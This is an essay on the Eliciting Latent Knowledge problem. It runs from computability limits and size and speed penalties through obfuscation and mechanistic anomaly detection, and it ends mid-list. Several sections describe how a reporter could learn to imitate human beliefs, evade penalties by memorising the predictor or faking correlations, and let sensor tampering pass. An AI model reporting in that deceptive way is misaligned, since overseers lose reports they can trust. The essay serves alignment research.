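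No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes $n\mapsto n+1$, an example used in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). Suppose an algorithm could. Take any program $Q$, and write a new program that runs $Q$ first and, once $Q$ stops, adds 1 to its own input. The new program computes $n\mapsto n+1$ if $Q$ stops, and outputs nothing if $Q$ doesn't. Running the algorithm on the new program would therefore reveal whether $Q$ stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every $Q$.

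Fox (2024) explains in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem is narrower than people sometimes assume. It rules out a single algorithm that decides the question for all programs, but somebody may still be able to settle it for a particular program. The theorem also concerns what programs compute rather than how they compute it. For example, it is easy to check whether a machine has exactly $n$ internal states, although the property is non-trivial.

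Whether a predictor represents the diamond depends on how it computes. Two programs can predict the same footage even if only one of them keeps track of the diamond, so Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply. But some questions about how programs work are also undecidable. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever set a given variable to 1.

A reporter has an easier job than these algorithms. It answers a question about one input, and the predictor has already finished running on that input, so the record of the run is finite. Undecidability matters more for certifying that the reporter will be right on every input, or that an arbitrary program is an accurate predictor.

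A fixed limit on running time removes the obstacle in principle. A program that stops within $t$ steps can read at most $t$ bits, so a checker could try every input the program can read. With $t=1000$ this could take $2^{1000}$ runs, which is impractical. A limit that grows with the input isn't enough. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs $Q$ for $n$ steps, and outputs 1 if $Q$ has stopped and 0 otherwise. It is fast, but checking whether it always outputs 0 requires determining whether $Q$ runs forever. A limit on program length alone leaves finitely many programs, so a correct list of answers exists, but no general procedure can produce the list for every length.

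Questions about what a predictor computes can be hard to answer even under a size limit. For Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a fixed number of inputs, all such questions are decidable. But even deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1 is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* continues Borchert and Stephan's search for versions of Rice's theorem that hold for circuits.

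Undecidability can't be the main problem, because AIXI-tl's programs already have limits on both length and running time, and according to Arbital there is still no known general rule for locating diamonds in them.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Even when every program is short and fast, people's labels may not determine the right answers in the remaining cases. Let $E$ be the cases that people can label, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be two ways of answering a question that agree on all of $E$ but disagree on a further case $x$. Suppose $f_A$ is right in world A and $f_B$ is right in world B. A method that uses only the predictor and the labels on $E$ gets the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same reporter, which is wrong about $x$ in at least one of them. If a false "yes, the diamond is safe" is unacceptable, the reporter can't safely say yes in either world. With ten unlabelled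 yes-or-no cases, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ways to complete the labels.

The argument doesn't apply to every pair of worlds. If the diamond is present in one world and missing in the other, but the predictor's internal state is the same in both, that state doesn't contain the answer, and the reporter isn't required to give it. The problem arises when the worlds differ in what the question means. In world A, "is the diamond there?" is about the diamond, which is how the direct translator answers it, while in world B it is about what a person would conclude from the footage, which is how the human simulator answers it.

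The argument shows that labels must be combined with a preference for some ways of extending them over others, but it doesn't show that no preference works. If it proved that the problem was impossible, it would also prove that nobody could learn to tell cats from dogs from labelled pictures, since the labeller could always have had a slightly different distinction in mind. People and machines do learn this from examples, because they have such a preference. If the class contains every predictor, the same preference has to pick out the right reporter inside every possible program, which is much harder than learning to tell cats from dogs.

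Limiting the reporter's length or running time excludes some rival answers, such as those that follow the true rule apart from a long list of arbitrary exceptions. But it doesn't exclude the human simulator when the simulator is simpler than the translator. A tight limit might even exclude the translator first, since translating from a strange program could take a lot of code.

### Predictors with no variable for the diamond

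A predictor can be a lookup table that lists every possible input with the right forecast. It can predict perfectly without any variable that tracks the diamond. The translation $\tau$ from its internal state to human concepts can then use only the input and the forecast, which are also all that the human simulator uses.

Such a predictor doesn't seem to know where the diamond is, by the signs of knowledge that Christiano and colleagues list, because no feature of the table's computation tracks the diamond. That might be a reason not to require an answer from the reporter, but the table would still steer the vault as skilfully as a predictor that does know, and the vault's owner would be no safer.

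A limit on size removes these tables, because the complete table for even a single black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ rows, or about $10^{30}$. A limit on running time doesn't remove them, because looking up a row is fast. A size limit still doesn't force a predictor to have a variable for the diamond. A compact program may mix small tables with calculation, or spread its information about the diamond over thousands of quantities. It may even be deliberately obfuscated, which is a problem for the class of efficient programs.

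### Whether a guarantee would prove too much

Some alignment researchers responded to the ELK report by arguing that any automatic solution with a strong guarantee would have implausible powers. They suppose that a method receives error-free labels from a narrow set of easy cases and returns a reporter that never outputs yes when the true answer is no, and correctly outputs yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

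People could then add the new cases to the easy set and apply the method again. They might need a new predictor with different sensors, but each reporter is reliable when it answers yes, so the combined yes answers are reliable too. If the process can always find another case, it can stop only when it has covered all of them. A finite set of easy labels would then be enough to answer every question, however strange the situation.

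The researchers doubt that this is possible, because people's values affect how they extend their concepts. They imagine surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, however, is still a good diamond. A system that treats the two cases differently seems to need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the labels covered only plain matters of fact. The researchers say they have not turned this into a formal proof of impossibility.

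Critics raised several objections to the step from one extra case to all of them. Real guarantees are probabilistic, and confidence falls with each round. If each round is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a hundred rounds are all right only about 37% of the time. The researchers suggested combining reporters trained on different sensors to lower the error rate, but these reporters can make the same mistakes because they learn from the same labels and physical world. One critic also pointed out that repetition can't create information, so anything learned in later rounds must already have followed from the original labels and assumptions. The researchers accepted this, but replied that nobody knows how much those labels imply, so the repetition might be a slow way of working it out.

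Other critics object that the reporter can call a case ambiguous, and a planner can choose a future in which the diamond is clearly safe. ELK's narrow questions exclude borderline cases anyway. The researchers answer that a reporter needs to understand people's values to know where the borderline cases begin. This worry is fair for the mirror-image dog, but it applies much less when a thief has plainly swapped the diamond for a fake.

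The mathematics also has a gap, because a method can improve forever without covering every case. For example, an essay classifier can keep improving by learning each time to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text, without getting any better at essays on new subjects.

These replies seem to defeat the argument against useful, limited solutions. The argument is stronger against a perfect guarantee that rests on labels alone. Labels don't provide enough information for that guarantee, so it also needs something else, such as an assumption about the predictor or a preference among reporters. A solution that must work for every program can't rely on an assumption about the predictor.

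### Strong predictors are complicated

One might hope that the most powerful predictors are elegant, with a short program that people could study once and for all. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved in 2006 that no computable predictor can be both short and very general. He measures the complexity $K$ of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. Let $P_n$ be the set of predictors that eventually stop making mistakes on every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$. Then, for some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $n$,

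$$p\in P_n \;\Longrightarrow\; K(p)>n-c .$$

The proof uses the same trick as Putnam's. Given a predictor $p$, we can write a program that runs $p$ to get its next prediction, outputs the opposite bit, and repeats. The program is only slightly longer than $p$, and $p$ gets every bit of its sequence wrong. So every short predictor fails on some simple sequence. The bound is nearly exact, since Legg also constructs predictors in $P_n$ whose complexity is about $n$ plus a term of order $\log n$.

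He then shows that, for any consistent formal system rich enough to express the claim, there is a level of $n$ above which nobody can prove in that system that any particular predictor belongs to $P_n$. He puts that level at around 1,000 for reasonable choices. The class of all computable predictors therefore includes some whose generality nobody could prove.

The theorem doesn't make ontology identification impossible, because a long program may still keep the diamond's position in one obvious variable that a short reporter could read. But it does rule out a single compact predictor that contains all the information in the others.

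Limiting running time changes the result. One simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program generates the $n$th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. On an input of length $n$, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, then predicts the next bit given by the first program whose output matches the data so far. At $n=100$ that takes around $2^{202}$ steps, which is too many to be practical. Legg notes that a version of the original theorem still holds if the measure of complexity takes running time into account.

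That simple predictor is also a useful test case for reporters. Its own code is short and contains nothing about diamonds. Any concept of a diamond would be inside the program it is currently copying, and that program can change with the next observation. A reporter that had learned to read the old program might then have to learn to read the new one from scratch.

### Whether the widest class is worth the trouble

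The main argument for using this class is that it requires no assumptions about how developers will build future systems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a similar case for Solomonoff's hypotheses, arguing that the computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg regards this as a real assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate. No such assumption is needed for predictors, because any predictor that runs on an ordinary computer is computable by definition.

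The class of computable predictors includes every predictor that matters, but so do much smaller classes. Any predictor that someone will run has to fit in a real machine and finish in a reasonable time. Limiting the class to efficient programs therefore keeps every real system while excluding the giant tables. If the limit on steps is fixed, it also removes undecidability.

The other argument is conceptual clarity. If nobody can say how to make diamonds even with unlimited computing power, faster computers won't solve the problem, and an error like AIXI-atomic's is easy to see when efficiency is ignored. A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the example creates part of the difficulty by tempting people to write down a model of the world and define diamond inside it, which everyone agrees is a dead end for real systems. The commenter suggested that whatever process first taught an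 agent what a word refers to could keep working as its model of physics changed. That may avoid hand-written definitions, but the process still has to learn about diamonds rather than about what looks like diamonds.

The widest class is therefore more useful as a source of test cases than as a standard for solutions. Nobody has proved that the standard is unreachable, partly because "knows" has no exact definition for arbitrary programs, but there is no candidate method for reaching it either. Arbital suggests narrowing the hypotheses to a "transparent" language, which could still express every computable sequence of observations without counting every program as an explanation. Its example, which it calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network, a Bayes net that extends over time. In such a network, one can at least ask what caused a picture of a diamond. But the network might represent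 the world only by simulating some other program, which would leave the diamond as hard to find as before.

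## Very large probabilistic models and the cost of translation

Christiano and colleagues build most of their counterexamples from predictors that reason with Bayes nets, which can have any number of variables. The main difficulty with this class is that translation takes a lot of work when the net is enormous.

### The Bayes net test case

Take a net with four yes-or-no variables: whether a thief came ($T$), whether someone hacked the camera ($H$), whether the diamond is present ($D$) and whether the footage shows a diamond ($V$). If arrows run from $T$ to $H$ and $D$, and from $H$ and $D$ to $V$, then

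$$P(T,H,D,V)=P(T)\,P(H\mid T)\,P(D\mid T)\,P(V\mid H,D).$$

Generating an imaginary scene is easy because it only requires picking a value for $T$, then for $H$ and $D$, then for $V$. Inferring the causes from the footage alone is harder because it requires weighing every combination of causes that could explain what was seen. $N$ yes-or-no variables have $2^N$ combinations, so a realistic predictor would have to approximate.

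The variables can be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on one wire. Christiano and colleagues expect their arguments to hold for richer probabilistic models, and they count deduction from logical premises as a kind of inference. They are less sure about models that aren't probabilistic.

For a version that people could train, they describe a variational autoencoder, a neural network that summarises each scene as a vector $z$ of hidden quantities. One part of the network predicts $z$ from the early footage $b$ and the actions $a$. Another infers $z$ after seeing the later footage $v$ as well, and a third produces footage from $z$. Training minimises

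$$D\big(q(z\mid b,a,v)\,\|\,p(z\mid b,a)\big)-\log p(v\mid z),$$

with $z$ drawn from $q$ in the second term. The first term is the gap between what the network expected and what it later inferred, and the second is large when it predicts the footage badly. The reporter reads $z$.

### Predictors that train other models

Christiano and colleagues put learned optimizers, which are predictors that learn or plan while they run, in a separate category. For example, once a predictor has identified the objects in a scene, it might train a small special-purpose model to simulate how they interact. That inner model can contain knowledge that appears nowhere else in the predictor, and there may be a new inner model for every input. The reporter would then have to solve a small ELK problem each time. Since people reward the reporter only for answers that look right, it could instead learn to train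 an inner reporter that imitates a human.

A predictor might also use an inner model to plan what to write on a kind of scratch paper. If it writes down a learning algorithm and runs it, we would need to search both the inner model and the scratch paper for hidden knowledge.

These cases are set aside because, until somebody knows how to train an honest reporter for an ordinary net, it's hard to say what the predictor should do with its own inner models. Christiano and colleagues have some rough ideas, such as locating the inner learner and applying ELK to it directly, or requiring the same kind of evidence for an inner reporter's answers as for an outer one's.

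They admit that the boundary is blurred. Inference in a large net is already a search for the best explanation, so every predictor in this class does some optimisation. They want to exclude optimisation that produces a new model nobody understands. Restricting the class to Bayes nets doesn't exclude it, because a large enough net can have variables that represent the steps of a learning algorithm. They describe the two difficulties as "genres of counterexamples", and they distrust research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other.

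### Models that no human could have built

AI assistants could try to make translation unnecessary by doing science until people understand everything the predictor understands. Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume that these assistants are honest and as capable as the available computation allows.

Even so, gradient descent may find some knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs, in which case doing science would exceed the resource limit. People change their minds in response to arguments and observations, and there is no reason to expect that process to yield the same knowledge as gradient descent for the same resources.

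This shows only that the problem could arise. A builder could defeat the argument by showing that groups of people can, with similar resources, learn anything gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues don't see how to show this, and they note that a breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could discover some feature by a given method.

The builder can also use imitative generalization, instead of science, to improve the human's own net. But, as in Christiano's story about simulating atoms, the best net may leave out diamonds and robbers. It may also keep the old variables but change what they track, which is worse if nobody notices.

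The usual example of an ontology mismatch is an AI that models the world as atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues doubt that a real mismatch would look like this. They also think it would be one of the easier cases, since scientists could trace how the AI's structures make up the familiar ones. An AI might instead predict society from strange principles about the spread of ideas, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a mess that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions of any kind. They point to large language models, in which researchers recognise only some of the computations, though they accept that such models may turn out to use mostly human concepts.

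Understanding a model may still be much easier than building it. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code and a program that turned it into video. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running code we might find the people and the furniture in a few years. The right correspondence could be obvious once we had it. Christiano and colleagues want a procedure for recognising that correspondence in any net the breaker proposes, but they don't have one.

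### The size argument

When two reporters give the same answers in training, a developer can still choose between them by adding a penalty $\Omega$ to the loss:

$$\text{minimise}\quad L(R)+\lambda\,\Omega(R).$$

If two reporters have equal loss, training should select the one with the smaller penalty $\Omega$. Complexity is a natural choice for this penalty. The human simulator must contain the whole human model, including how its concepts relate and how to do inference with them, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are, widens the gap in complexity because the translator then needs only a few definitions.

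The breaker responds by enlarging the predictor. Let $K_{\text{tr}}(N)$ be the length of the translator for a predictor with $N$ variables, and let $K_{\text{sim}}$ be the length of the simulator. $K_{\text{sim}}$ depends on the human's net and on how to read the predicted video, so it stays roughly constant as $N$ grows. If $K_{\text{tr}}$ keeps rising, there is some size $N^*$ beyond which

$$K_{\text{tr}}(N)>K_{\text{sim}},$$

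and the penalty then selects the wrong reporter.

To see why $K_{\text{tr}}$ might rise, suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor tracks rigid bodies, the translator has to define a person in terms of rigid bodies. If the predictor tracks molecules, the translator may also have to define rigid bodies in terms of molecules, and atoms and fields add further layers of definitions.

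Size alone doesn't make translation hard. Adding a million variables that have nothing to do with people leaves the translator unchanged, and a repetitive net may have a short translation however big it is. But in a worst-case game, the breaker needs only one family of predictors that become harder to translate as they get larger.

### Working it through in the Game of Life

The Game of Life example provides such a family. Its humans count the live cells in 1,000 by 1,000 blocks, and their model has seven kinds of thing. Five have a typical size and behaviour. For example, one has size 13 and moves horizontally or vertically at speed 2. The other two, "active" and "stable", are catch-all categories for confusing patterns. The model also includes rules of thumb, such as "an active region becomes stable on 10% of steps".

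The simulator has to store these rules. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. Christiano and colleagues argue that the rules grow more slowly, because a spaceship (a pattern that travels across the grid) can be much larger and still just move in a straight line. For large enough objects, the translator is then longer than the simulator.

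They give no figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose each of the five objects fills a box of $s$ cells and the translator stores one bit per cell. Suppose the simulator needs 40,000 bits, plus $100\sqrt{s}$ bits for rules that get slightly more detailed as objects grow. The lengths are equal when

$$5s=40{,}000+100\sqrt{s},$$

which gives $s=10{,}000$.

| Cells per object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Penalty selects |
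|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 41,000 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Either |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 140,000 | Simulator |

If the reporter has to recognise only one kind of object, the translator stores one pattern instead of five, and the crossing rises to about 65,600 cells. Narrower questions therefore make the crossing happen at a larger size, but they don't prevent it.

The example depends on patterns that don't compress. If a short program can build a spaceship of a million cells, the translator can store the program instead of the picture. The predictor is impractical because it goes through every possible history of the grid, and a single block has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible starting states. An impractical predictor is acceptable in a counterexample about the length of reporters, but it doesn't show that any usable predictor behaves this way.

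Christiano and colleagues make the same argument about running time: the translator must compare every cell in a pattern, while the simulator works with coarse counts, which they assume take little time to read. Counting a block from scratch would mean checking a million cells, but the predictor must do that anyway to make its forecast, so the assumption is reasonable if the reporter can reuse the result.

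A cleverer penalty also seems to fail in the Game of Life. Renumbering a predictor's variables breaks a translator but not a simulator, so developers could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorising what its predictor should look like and giving nonsense answers if it finds anything else. Memorising a predictor normally takes a lot of space, but a few short rules govern every cell in the Game of Life. However, the predictor also needs a description of likely starting conditions, which in our world would have to include all its information about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't regard the question as completely settled.

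### Penalties on computing time

A penalty on computing time looks more promising, since the predictor has already done the difficult inference. The translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to do inference again in the human's net. But in a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, almost any question might involve a great many of them, and even a fast operation on each one adds up. If inference in the human's net took a fixed amount of time, the penalty would eventually favor the simulator as the predictor grew.

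Inference in the human's net can be extremely hard. If the camera shows an encrypted message, for example, working out the original text may be practically impossible. The simulator can only do the best inference it can, and more computation improves the result. That could give the translator a lasting advantage, but only if the training questions include problems that the predictor has solved and that the simulator needs a lot of computation to solve. The encrypted message doesn't help because neither of them can decrypt it. Direct translation would also have to save more time than any other shortcut the reporter might learn. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that a set of training questions could achieve this, and they find the approach more hopeful than a complexity penalty.

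*Musings on the Speed Prior* gives reasons to be more sceptical of speed penalties. If the penalty on time is strong enough, the best reporter is a lookup table that has memorised the training answers. To avoid this, developers must also penalise complexity, and then the translator may again score worse than other reporters because it is long. Speed penalties can also favour rules that don't generalise. Suppose a model learns to predict balls bouncing around in a box, and in training the balls hit only their neighbours. Checking only neighbours is faster, but it fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would help in this case. One commenter proposed measuring time in a physical circuit, where longer wires take longer to use. This would make huge tables slow, but it would not shorten the translator.

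Developers could also penalize the reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. The predictor forecasts the footage last, so an honest reporter should be able to answer from variables computed earlier. But a thief might first hack the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the hack succeeds, the predictor has enough information to determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. The dishonest answer is therefore available earlier and receives a smaller penalty.

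Several of the 197 proposals that the Alignment Research Center received for solving ELK would have penalised reporters for reading too many variables, according to its *ELK prize results*. This penalty assumes that the answer to a question sits in a small and predictable part of the predictor. But a predictor might keep a list of statements in some internal language and store each fact it infers wherever there is room. An honest reporter would have to search the list, so developers would have to let it choose what to read. A bad reporter can then use the same freedom to stop reading as soon as it has enough information to predict what a human will believe.

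Checking answers across many inputs is harder to evade. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, an innocent-looking action raises the chance of camera tampering to 49%, but people think it is still 1%. The vault also has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. Given that action, the predictor assigns about a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe, while a human would assign 2%. A simulator explains the predictor's 50% as a human would, assigning about 25% to tampering, 25% to a successful defence, and almost nothing to both at once. This creates a strange negative correlation between tampering and defence, which developers could look for and penalise. A direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without that correlation.

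To fake the right correlations, a bad reporter has to know where the human's probabilities are wrong. It could find out by running the predictor repeatedly, but an intermediate model might be enough. Suppose the human's net has size $n$, the intermediate model $2n$ and the predictor $10^{12}n$. If the compute for a run is proportional to model size, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take $2{,}000n$ units of compute, which is trivial compared with translating the full predictor. So although the check increases the compute needed to cheat, translation still takes more when the predictor is large enough.

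### Growing the predictor in small steps

If a large jump in size is the problem, developers could try to avoid it by training a series of predictors $M_1,\dots,M_m$, each slightly more complex than the last, with reporters $R_1,\dots,R_m$. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals of this kind. The penalty applies only to the change from $R_k$ to $R_{k+1}$. For a simple enough first predictor, direct translation may well be the easiest method. After that, switching to a simulator always incurs some minimum penalty, so if the steps are small enough, updating the translator should incur a smaller one.

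In the Center's counterexample, a predictor first models the Game of Life cell by cell. It then also begins to model gliders, the small patterns that move diagonally, and averages the two forecasts. The glider model can start with almost no weight, so the predictions change smoothly. But an honest reporter needs a new translation for the glider model all at once, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier. The resulting reporter's honesty then depends on how the predictor represents each fact.

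The predictor might have its own translation between gliders and cells for modeling an important region in more detail, and the reporter could build on that. In the difficult cases, though, translation is more complicated than either model, and the predictor may gain more by improving the glider model until it replaces the cell model. The proposal therefore relies on an assumption about how concepts change during training, and on the predictor growing gradually.

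### What a limit on size would buy

Christiano and colleagues concede that the example of people in a room can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. Once the predictor tracks the most basic fields, there are no lower layers to add. But they argue that other mismatches could make translation harder, and that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks. An upper limit on the translator's length also doesn't help if that limit is much greater than the simulator's length.

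Some methods would work if the predictor's size had a fixed limit $B$. If the crossing point $N^*$ is above $B$, a plain complexity penalty selects the translator for every predictor under the limit. With the invented Game of Life numbers, the penalty works for every object smaller than 10,000 cells, so those objects don't require a more sophisticated method.

Limiting a predictor's parameters isn't enough without also limiting its computation. A few rules describe the Game of Life, but its grid can have any number of cells, so a predictor with few parameters can still have an enormous net. Even a small $N$ doesn't guarantee a short translation. A yes-or-no answer that depends on 20 yes-or-no variables in an arbitrary way takes a table of $2^{20}$ rows, or about a million. The limit helps only if there is also some reason to think that human concepts are fairly simple functions of the predictor's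 variables.

The crossing point also depends on how complex the simulator is. Better-informed human labellers raise the crossing point, because the simulator then has to imitate people who have had a lot of help from AI. The Alignment Research Center accepts that such a simulator could be too slow or complex to compete, but says that showing this would take a new argument. But a good predictor of the human world may already contain a model of people, which the simulator can reuse. If reuse cuts the fixed part of the simulator from 40,000 bits to 4,000 in the invented example, the crossing point drops from 10,000 cells to 1,600. Christiano and colleagues treat reuse as a side issue because their counterexamples work without it, but it could determine whether a size limit is low enough for anyone relying on one.

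In the caricature, a method fails at $10^9$ parameters in a pure Bayes net and at $10^{12}$ in a messy real system, which is a 1,000-fold margin. Scaling through that margin might take long enough for developers to build something better, but they would need to know roughly where the failure begins, and a reporter that has started to imitate people shows no obvious sign of it on questions that people can check. A size limit also doesn't help with a predictor that is under the limit but whose code conceals which variables matter.

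## Every efficient program: when structure may be impossible to detect

A predictor can be small enough to run and still be impossible to read. Let the class $\mathcal{C}$ contain every program, or every circuit of logic gates, that is efficient enough to run. This excludes the giant lookup tables and the Bayes nets that nobody could evaluate, but keeps every predictor that anyone will use. In proofs, "efficient" usually means polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class also contains programs that somebody has deliberately scrambled.

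### What scrambled code can hide

*On the (im)possibility of obfuscating programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012) describes obfuscation as making a program "unintelligible" without changing what it does. Ideally, a person with the code would learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it. The paper proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, so cryptographers turned to a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation.

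An obfuscator $\mathcal{O}$ takes a circuit, makes some random choices and returns a new circuit with the same outputs. It meets the weaker standard if, for any two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ of equal size that agree on every input, and for any polynomial-time test $T$,

$$\Big|\Pr[T(\mathcal{O}(C_0))=1]-\Pr[T(\mathcal{O}(C_1))=1]\Big|\ \text{ is negligible.}$$

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center wrote in 2026 that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist, and that they would work on the algorithm inside a neural network as well as on any other. In *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, Ilango and Lombardi assume that such obfuscators exist to derive other results.

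Let $C_0$ be a predictor that computes the diamond's position and then the footage, and let $C_1$ be a predictor of the same size that makes the same forecasts without ever computing the position. If a reporter can read the position out of $\mathcal{O}(C_0)$, it must succeed just as often on $\mathcal{O}(C_1)$, because otherwise comparing its answers with the truth would tell the two apart. So inspecting the scrambled code reveals only what could also be learned from the scrambled version of every other program with the same size and predictions. For some programs, cryptographers expect this to be no more than anyone could learn by running them.

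If such obfuscators exist, no efficient method can recover the original variables of every efficient program. This doesn't imply that the diamond's position can be hidden. Perhaps any efficient program that forecasts the footage well has to compute the position in some recoverable way, in which case no program like $C_1$ exists.

A scrambled predictor can also have a good reporter. The reporter could contain the original program, run it on the same input and read off the diamond's position. It would be fast, and probably shorter than the scrambled predictor. The person who did the scrambling could write this reporter, but a method given only the scrambled code has no feasible way to find it. The requirement that a good reporter exists is therefore easy to confuse with the requirement that someone can find it.

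### Two reasons for the same output

In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asked in 2022 whether the first requirement could fail, even for code that nobody has scrambled. Take a function $f$ that outputs 1 for clearly different reasons on different inputs. A simple example is

$$f(x)=A(x)\ \text{or}\ B(x),$$

where anyone can find the reason by computing $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ separately. In general, a discriminator is an efficient procedure that takes an input with $f(x)=1$ and determines which mechanism was responsible. Christiano's question is whether every pair of sufficiently distinct mechanisms has one.

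The question mattered to ARC because of an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to avoid decoding the predictor's concepts. In training, the predicted sensor readings agree because they all reflect the same diamond, whereas after tampering they agree because somebody designed the fake to look coherent. If tampering always involves a distinct mechanism, and distinct mechanisms always have a discriminator, the vault's owner could reject any plan whose footage looks good for an unusual reason.

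Christiano's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$, called the base.
2. Find the remainder when $a^n$ is divided by $n$. Repeated squaring makes this fast even when $n$ has hundreds of digits.
3. Pass $n$ if the remainder is $a$.

Primes pass for every base, and most other numbers fail quickly. With $n=15$ and $a=2$, for example, $2^{15}=32{,}768$ leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 isn't prime.

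The number $561=3\times11\times17$ passes for every base. Fermat's little theorem states that if $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$. Subtracting 1 from each of the three prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all of these divide 560:

$$560=2\times280=10\times56=16\times35.$$

So $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, unless that prime divides $a$. Multiplying by $a$ shows that $a^{561}$ and $a$ have the same remainder for each of the three primes. This also holds when the prime divides $a$, since both remainders are then 0. The difference $a^{561}-a$ is therefore a multiple of all three primes, and hence of their product, 561.

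Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers. Each is a product $n$ of several different primes, where $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for every prime factor $p$. A prime $n$ meets this divisibility condition trivially, because its only prime factor is $n$ itself, while a Carmichael number meets it through what Christiano calls "a bunch of favorable coincidences".

The Miller–Rabin test, which is only a little more complicated, does tell the two apart. It keeps halving the exponent and looks at the remainders:

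$$2^{560}\equiv1,\qquad 2^{280}\equiv1,\qquad 2^{140}\equiv67 \pmod{561}.$$

The last two lines of arithmetic show that 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, since $67^2=4{,}489=8\times561+1$. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and $-1$ (560). Since 67 is neither, 561 can't be prime. Only ten of the bases from 1 to 560 fail to show that 561 is composite.

### From primes to the SmartVault

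Christiano's own version of the analogy has sensors that show smiling faces, but it carries over to the vault.

| Number theory | SmartVault |
|---|---|
| $n$ passes the Fermat test | The predicted footage shows the diamond |
| $n$ is prime | The diamond is there |
| $n$ is a Carmichael number | Somebody has tampered with the camera |
| Searching for an $n$ that passes and has some further property | Searching for actions with good footage against a capable thief |
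| The Miller–Rabin test | A discriminator that detects tampering |

There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that always pass the Fermat test. Someone who tried the test on random numbers would probably never meet a Carmichael number, and would reasonably introduce the idea of a prime to explain why some numbers always pass. If they then asked a computer for a number above 3 that always passes and is divisible by 3, it would return a Carmichael number, 561, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3.

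The danger arises when the further property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers. In the vault, protecting the diamond may get harder as thieves improve, so plans that tamper with the camera would make up a growing share of the plans that produce good footage.

Adding a few Carmichael numbers to the training data would help only if there were a better test to learn. The number 561 does pass the Fermat test, and the predictor is likewise correct that the footage will show a diamond. The search can use that correct forecast to find a plan that tampers with the camera.

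The example would be a counterexample to Christiano's claim if the Fermat test worked as it does but no efficient procedure could separate primes from Carmichael numbers. Miller–Rabin separates them efficiently, so the example isn't a counterexample.

### What the lack of a discriminator would mean

The training strategies in the ELK report try to arrange the loss so that honest answers score well. If no efficient discriminator exists, this doesn't help, because gradient descent can't learn one, however low its loss would have been. According to the Alignment Research Center, people could then have perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations and still be unable to train a reporter that tells them whether they are safe. Previously, the main difficulty had been that nobody could label the hard cases.

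Interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, has the same problem. It could help if an efficient discriminator for tampering exists but no loss function rewards it. If none exists, a person who understands the predictor in some other sense still can't tell which plans involve tampering.

Christiano finds that most of the other alignment approaches he considers run into the same obstacle. Debate and amplification, in which AI systems help people judge difficult answers, may need opaque predictors to stay competitive, which would require solving ELK for those predictors. Without such predictors, the system may be weaker rather than deceptive, though he thinks a large enough loss of competitiveness could also be catastrophic. Research on how training shapes a model's values also faces the problem if planning with a sophisticated predictor is an effective way to make decisions,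 because a trained system may plan this way internally.

Under the ELK report's requirement, one could argue that the reporter doesn't have to answer because the predictor doesn't know whether the diamond is there. Christiano rejects this argument while "knowledge" is so vague, because it would let people explain away any failure by appealing to the part of the concept they don't understand. It would still be a disaster if a system skilfully disempowered people without knowing it. He concedes that this situation would be extremely weird.

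He offers three fallbacks in case distinct mechanisms can be indistinguishable.

- Make tampering harder than the task. Developers could install many redundant sensors and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses. They would only have to judge whether a given record of actions and observations might involve tampering, and they could reject anything odd. But if a "sensor reading" is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, then anyone who takes over the data centre has tampered with every sensor at once. Christiano also dislikes relying on a balance of physical power in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could.
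- Make tampering impossible to do by accident. If random or merely competent actions almost never fool the sensors, then something must be aiming at tampering whenever it happens. The part of the system that proposes actions might then contain the distinction, even if the predictor doesn't. But a proposer might find successful plans without making the distinction, just as a predictor can recognise them without making it.
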